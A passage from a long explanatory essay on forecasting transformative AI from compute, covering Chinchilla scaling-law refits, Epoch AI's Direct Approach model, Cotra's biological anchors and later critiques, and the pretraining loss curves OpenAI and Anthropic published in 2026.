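Within the range of the experiments, the original constants and the refit predict nearly the same loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the unrounded original constants predict a loss of 2.5305 and the refit predicts 2.5301. At 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the predictions differ by about 1%. But the original constants attribute less of the loss to the floor and more to limited data, and the loss from limited data shrinks more slowly under them as the data grows. Far beyond the experiments, this term determines the compute estimate. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by about 10^7 under the original constants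 and by about 10^5.6 under the refit.

The formula can therefore be useful for training the next model but unreliable for predicting the distant future. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible ways of counting the parameters in the Chinchilla models. The counts differed by up to 15.2%, but all three led to a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

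They then deliberately shifted the parameter counts by a constant of up to about 40 million in either direction, which moved the fitted exponent α anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481. A tenfold reduction in the part of the loss that depends on model size would take about 100,000 times as many parameters with the lowest exponent and about 120 times as many with the highest. This was a severe test, since the smallest Chinchilla model had only 42 million parameters, but it shows how strongly the smallest models influence the fitted exponent.

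For an ideal judge to need 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.00023 nats. The refit's estimate of the irreducible loss, E, has a standard error of 0.03, about 130 times larger. So even if someone trained such a model, they could not confirm from its measured loss that it had reached the threshold.

### From compute to dates

Epoch AI built a forecasting model on the Direct Approach. The model's threshold was transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The main inputs came from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The required length of text had an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based loosely on the length of a scientific paper, which Epoch AI put at 5,600 tokens. The slowdown factor had a median of 53, with about a 15% chance of being below 10 and the same chance of being above 290.

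The slowdown factor greatly lowers the compute requirement. At the median, experts would need 5,600 tokens to identify a model that an ideal judge could identify in about 105. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and 10-to-1 odds, training such a model would take 10^30.9 FLOP under the original constants and 10^28.6 under the refit, the latter being about 75 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

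Epoch AI made two adjustments to the resulting distribution. First, it shifted probability away from values below or just above 10^25 FLOP, because developers had already used some of those amounts of compute without producing transformative AI. Second, because the method gives an upper bound, it moved every value closer to 10^25 by shrinking its distance in orders of magnitude to five-sevenths. A requirement of 10^39 FLOP, for example, becomes 10^35. The choice of five-sevenths is a judgment.

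The model then projected how much effective compute developers could use each year, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Physical compute depended on spending and hardware prices, and spending on one training run could grow only until it reached a small share of world output. Epoch AI based its rate of algorithmic progress on computer vision, where it had estimated gains of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and adjusted the rate for possible differences between fields.

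In the published results, transformative AI has a 57% chance of arriving by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year is 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

The results changed with the version and the inputs. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 review by the AI-scenario research group Convergence Analysis, quoted a median of 2033 from Epoch AI's interactive version and then varied the inputs. Making the text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076.

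The reviewers also put the refitted constants into an older Epoch AI notebook that made different assumptions. Correcting the fitting error lowered the median compute from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044.

Epoch AI had allowed for errors in the constants, but crudely. It gave β a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.28 and varied each constant independently. In the example with an ideal judge and 10,000 tokens, moving β alone one standard deviation either way gives requirements from 10^40 to about 10^54 FLOP. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because in a real fit B changes to compensate for a change in β. Epoch AI's description of the model also gives A as 306, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had 406.4. If the simulation used 306, it made little difference, because the data term dominates at this scale.

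Epoch AI wrote that these results illustrate what an extrapolation from current trends would predict and do not represent its overall view. Its compute-based framework gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, which is far more cautious than the model's 57% by 2030. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that the Direct Approach would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he hoped that something like it could become a better foundation than existing models. His central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable upper limit.

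### Whether imitation is the right threshold

A system can be competent without resembling a person. A strong Go program may play moves that no human would choose, as Barnett and Besiroglu themselves point out. Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) likewise calls indistinguishability sufficient but not necessary for human-level performance. Much of the difference between a model's text and human text may also have little to do with ability. A model lowers its loss by learning which names, spellings and turns of phrase people use, and a judge can use any of these to tell the two kinds of text apart.

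Barnett and Besiroglu accept this, which is why they call the result an upper bound. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as models that generate text token by token remained the dominant approach. But an increase in compute of that size can take decades if it comes only from cheaper hardware.

The argument for an upper bound depends on a more serious question, whether imitation is sufficient. Loss is an average over tokens, so a rarely used skill contributes very little to it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that a model which can't perform the step gives the right token about one-seventh of the probability it should. This adds only 0.0002 nats per token to the loss. From this weakness alone, an ideal judge would need about 11,500 tokens to reach 10-to-1 odds that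 the text came from the model, and over a million if the step came up once in a million tokens. The model could therefore pass as human for the length of a paper and still lack the ability that matters most in research.

One reply is to require a longer text, since a rare weakness will eventually show. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by treating the required length as uncertain, and they consider it perhaps the largest uncertainty in the method. But each tenfold increase in length raises the compute by five to seven orders of magnitude. Another reply is to fit the scaling law to scientific writing, where difficult steps are presumably more common than in web text. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the Chinchilla constants apply only to the models and data of that study.

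The allowance for human judges weakens the argument further. A slow judge misses many of the flaws that would show an ideal judge that a text is less likely to be human, but a mistake in a proof is still a mistake when the reader overlooks it. Yet worse judges make the forecast date for transformative AI earlier, because a model has less to get right before it passes. Using an ideal judge would avoid this, but it would raise the compute requirement by about ten orders of magnitude in the worked example.

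A finished paper also leaves out most of the work that produced it, including failed experiments and data collection. Barnett answers that a model that reliably wrote sound and honest papers would have to be part of a process that performed those steps. That seems right, but a judge who sees only the paper can't always tell whether the data are real.

After training a model to imitate human text, developers now also reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. This can improve its results without lowering its loss on human text, and may make its writing easier to distinguish from human writing. DeepSeek's R1 carried out far longer chains of steps than the similarly sized DeepSeek-V3 because of this training. Epoch AI had acknowledged that someone might find a more efficient way to automate reasoning. If imitation is sufficient, the upper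 bound still holds, but it is less useful for predicting when a system trained by other means will reach the same ability.

Parts of the method can be tested, which Barnett and Besiroglu considered an advantage over projections based on the brain. To measure the slowdown factor, they proposed revealing texts to volunteers one word at a time and rewarding them for identifying the author quickly and with well-calibrated confidence. Researchers could then compare how many words the volunteers and an ideal judge would need. They also suggested applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Programs have already mastered these games, so researchers could check whether the predicted upper bound exceeds the compute the programs needed, and by how much. The 2023 paper reports no results from either test.

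## Compute requirements derived from brains and evolution

Brain-based projections, the older alternative to the Direct Approach, treat the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. They use the amount of computation a brain performs, or the amount evolution needed to produce one, as a guide to how much a machine would need.

### How fast a brain computes

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^13 operations per second to match a human brain, and expected personal computers to be that fast by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the estimate to 10^14. He reasoned that a vision program needs about 10^9 instructions per second to do what the retina does, and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. He predicted from the trend in computer speeds that cheap machines would reach 10^14 in the 2020s.

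In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing speed from its connections. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

At the 2023 price of an H100, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. That is one six-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure but a third of Moravec's, so Moravec's hardware date was roughly right.

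The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on how much compute it would take to match the human brain in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

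A single H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, but a chip as fast as a brain still needs the right program. Developers find that program through training, so a forecast must also include an estimate of training compute.

### The six biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt at that estimate. TAI stands for transformative AI, the threshold Epoch AI later used in its forecasting model. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it.

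She considered six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity, and gave them probabilities that add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six underestimate the compute required.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
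| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

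The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because machines need far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. She then lowered the probability she gave to amounts below 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that companies would already have built transformative AI if it took so little compute. This moved the median to 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the original 10^24 FLOP.

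For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She thought engineers could probably use less, because population sizes in nature were not chosen to save computation and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence.

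The genome anchor, one of the six, is based on the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. Evolution produced compact instructions that build a large brain, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted this because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and the same reasoning implies that a developer could have spent about $2 million to train a model that learns unfamiliar video games in an hour. Nobody had done this by 2020, although several groups had worked on similar problems.

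### From a brain-sized network to a year

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

C = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in subjective seconds.

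To find P, she noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about a hundred times as many as Kimi K3.

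Her estimates for the constants were about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so the number of training examples is

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

or about two per parameter. The last input, H, is the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For the medium-horizon anchor the median is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours:

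C = 10^16 × 32,000 × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra entered the inputs as probability distributions rather than single values, and her median came out lower, at 3 × 10^34.

She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, and she expected models trained this way to handle customer service and routine coding. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability that evolution selected for over generations lasting months or years. However, human trainers can reward a promising step before its final result is known, and a system can build a long argument from short steps.

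Most training would mix tasks with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra imagined giving a share q of the training data to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

To turn compute into a date, she assumed that $1 would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of US output, which would grow by 3% a year. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms would halve the required compute every two years until they had reduced it a thousandfold. The table applies these assumptions to her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with US output at $21 trillion in 2020.

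| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Required compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

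The training run becomes affordable in 2044. Epoch AI reports that all the anchors together give an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Ten trillion times the computation of evolution

A compute-optimal model with 10^26 parameters would take about 10^54 FLOP to train. That is about ten trillion times the evolution anchor, Cotra's rough estimate of the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

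Under her assumptions, no developer could ever afford such a run. She assumed that better algorithms would cut the evolution anchor 100,000-fold, to 10^36 FLOP, which a developer could afford in the late 2070s. The same reduction would bring 10^54 FLOP down to 10^49. She expected hardware to level off at about 10^24 FLOP per dollar, so the largest budget in 2100 would buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, trillions of times too little.

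The compute required could exceed the evolution anchor, because the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments, and because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. If intelligence arises on only one in ten trillion Earth-like planets, repeating evolution until it produced intelligence would take about 10^54 FLOP on average. Nobody knows the real odds, but Zhan and colleagues' projection doesn't use an estimate of them.

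A more likely explanation is that their target measures something other than intelligence. The figure of 10^26 parameters is based on guessing the next word in general web text, which people do badly. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans predicted the next token of web text less accurately than even small language models. A person would therefore probably fall short of the Autonomous Level on this test, despite being autonomous in the ordinary sense and having at most 10^15 synapses. The projection may show how slowly current models improve at this task, but it is weak evidence about how large a generally capable system must be.

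### Whether biology constrains engineers

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that estimating compute requirements from biology fails because brains and computers use computation so differently that an amount measured in one is a poor guide to the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The compute needed also depends on how well researchers understand the problem, and he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another biological estimate putting general AI 30 years away.

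Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. He had earlier defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. If 2020 methods and enough hardware would produce transformative AI by some year, researchers who are also looking for better methods should produce it by then.

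This reply defends the method but weakens the case for 2050, because if the calculation gives something like an upper bound, the best guess should be earlier. Yudkowsky also argued for an earlier date, because he thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a better approach before the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that deep learning succeeded quickly and that the new paradigm he expected had not appeared. Cotra was right that more compute would drive progress. But models with about 1% of the parameters she assumed now do skilled work, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about using the brain to estimate the size a model needs.

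According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the biological anchors report in April 2020, objected mainly to its use of a weighted mixture of anchors. The anchors contradict one another, and their medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so the mixture is hard to interpret. However, Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

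### The argument that compute will stay too expensive

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, came to the opposite conclusion from a much higher estimate of the brain's speed, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. They also set a higher threshold than Cotra did, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs, which they put at $25 an hour.

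"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" looks at the cost of running general AI rather than training it. It estimates that computer hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and expects it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years. It allows for a lot of uncertainty about software, giving an 80% chance that general AI would need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Combining the hardware and software estimates gives a 16% chance that running costs will fall below $25 an hour by 2043.

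Running costs falling far enough is one of ten conditions. The others include inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%), producing enough chips and power (46%), and avoiding delays from regulation (70%) and war (70%). Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and the product of all ten is 0.4%. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would still be only 2.5%, so the low figure comes mainly from the other nine conditions.

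The size of the compute obstacle depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's compute. An H100, with its share of a data center and five years of electricity, costs about $55,000, or $1.26 an hour over the five years. At Cotra's estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second, a human-equivalent system would need ten H100s and cost about $13 an hour, which is already below the threshold. At 10^20 FLOP per second, it would cost about $126,000 an hour.

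Current models are evidence for the lower estimate. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating 100 tokens a second takes about 10^13 FLOP per second, a ten-millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lower figure for the brain. V4-Pro can't replace most workers, but it would be surprising if doing so required ten million times as much computation.

### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, become more optimistic about training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected.

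Participants in a forecasting tournament that year erred in the other direction. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares their forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with Cotra's. Putting their numbers into her model moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. They badly underestimated spending. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million, more than the participants had predicted for 2024.

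Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware held up well. Together they implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's used about 5 × 10^26. Her largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet measure and optimize for it directly.

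In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 John Crox checked both sets of inputs against Epoch AI's data. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the results, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3. Over five years, this difference compounds to a factor of about 230. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

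The medium-horizon example changes just as much. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the requirement had fallen to about 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP by 2025. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year from 4 × 10^26 FLOP would reach it in 2030, 14 years earlier than in the table. This calculation ignores Cotra's ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress. Applying her thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress would move the date to about 2034.

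A date near 2030 doesn't prove that the corrected inputs are right, because a much smaller compute requirement can produce the same date without faster algorithms. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 by changing only Cotra's distribution of required compute, which he considers the most important and most subjective part of the model. In the medium-horizon example, Cotra's original growth rates also lead to 2030 if the requirement starts 100,000 times lower, at 3 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^34.

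Cotra now works at METR and publishes shorter-term forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would become almost fully automated that year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts across the board. By March she considered her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026).

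## When better methods move the curve

Cotra's forecast erred most on algorithmic progress, which the Survival Game projection leaves out. Zhan and colleagues assume that hardware improves for 70 years while the line relating a model's size to its decay rate stays as fitted to the Qwen2.5 models. Better training methods keep moving that line, though it is hard to measure how far.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

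Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure gains by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain, so a run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of 2025 is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods.

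Estimates of the yearly gain vary a lot. Thompson and colleagues' regression on image recognition implies about 2.2-fold a year, and Crox's check of Cotra's inputs gave threefold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions tenfold gains a year, but only as a rumor.

A disclosure from Anthropic makes the higher figures easier to believe. In December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. (This training figure matches the projected 10^26 parameters only by coincidence.) Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so Anthropic trained stronger models about a year later with less than a fifth of the compute. Some of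 the gap may reflect differences between the two companies rather than a year of progress.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Developers would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic training data and later stages of training, but a forecast that tracks only the largest training run would miss most of the progress.

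### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

The Chinchilla study is a real example. Suppose that its rule for splitting compute between parameters and training tokens and the 2020 rule lead to the same model at 10^20 FLOP, with 20 tokens per parameter, and diverge as budgets grow. The refitted Chinchilla formula then gives the compute required to reach the same loss under each rule.

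| Compute under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Compute for the same loss under the Chinchilla rule (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^20 | None |
| 10^22 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 1.5-fold |
| 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 4.7-fold |
| 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23-fold |

The same idea yields a 1.5-fold or a 23-fold gain, depending on the scale of the test. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the scale at which it was measured.

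Companies increase their compute while they improve their methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, or 3.3 times what the 2026 run used, but some of this 3.3-fold gain appears only because the second run was larger. To remove this effect, the company would train a model with 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Over ten years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain compounds to a factor of about 170,000, compared with about 9,500 for a 2.5-fold gain.

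Davidson wants the second figure because he is asking what happens if AI takes over AI research while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. The first figure is more suitable for a projection in which hardware keeps growing, but some of the efficiency gains stop if compute stops growing.

### The loss data of 2026

Outsiders could only guess at most of this until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He sees modern AI mostly as a set of techniques for harnessing one process, which is training a good predictor on a very large body of data.

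OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the loss on the word is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. The log-perplexity is the average loss over every token in the test text.

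The test text is OpenAI's own unpublished code, so a model can't score well by having memorized it from the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion of that model, quotes a speaker as saying that the internal codebase is still the best of many held-out tests.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits put the speedup at four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line is based on less than a year of models and excludes an unreleased one from November with a loss of 0.732, lower than the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best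 released model.

Ordinary scaling laws predict the opposite pattern, in which the yearly drop in loss gets smaller. They make the reducible loss a power law in effective compute, so if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage. For example, with a loss of 0.90, a floor of 0.5 and the Chinchilla exponent of about 1/6 for compute, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires effective compute to grow 1.4-fold. A fall of 0.156 requires 19-fold growth, and an equal fall the next year requires about 450-fold growth. These numbers are rough because the true floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, but with any positive floor, a steady fall in loss requires effective compute to grow by a larger factor each year.

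Anthropic released its own curve on December 4, 2026. 机器之心 lists the values.

| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| August 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.238 |
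| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| September 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

Each company uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and then by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier pace. Much of the speedup comes from the unreleased models. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model the public can use, has a loss of 0.237, only 0.013 below Mythos Preview. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, and that the contrast is partly due to OpenAI's loss being so flat before 2026.

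### Why the loss fell faster

The most mundane explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession, using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

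The earlier data fit this well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year. If the improvements were merely late, this average is probably closer to the underlying pace than either 0.022 or 0.156, and the steep part of the curve will not last.

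OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so larger training runs and better methods would look the same on it. Raschka would like to see training FLOP there instead. Scale would explain the fall if the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, and better methods would explain it if the new models lay below that curve.

AI might also be speeding up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look anyone outside a company has had, based on 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration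 to AI assistance. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests another cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so the cause at Anthropic may have been the same kind of training, arriving a year later. This would explain the benchmark scores without any help from AI systems doing research. It wouldn't directly explain a faster fall in loss, which developers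 measure before that training begins.

The last possibility is that the measurement is misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens raises the average loss per token even if the model is just as good, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Such an error could hide progress around 2024, but it could hardly cause a fall that began in 2026. Toby Ord, whose work on half-lives appeared earlier, has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Recent models also train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Anthropic's curve, measured on different text, also steepened, which is some evidence that the shape isn't purely an artifact.

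### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is measured partway through a model's development, so two models with the same loss can differ enormously in capability by the time they are used. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. The table lists these scores, as reported by 机器之心, beside the losses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales.

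| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

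o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, though their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

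One comparison across many models puts a number on the missing part. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, collected 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of each base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

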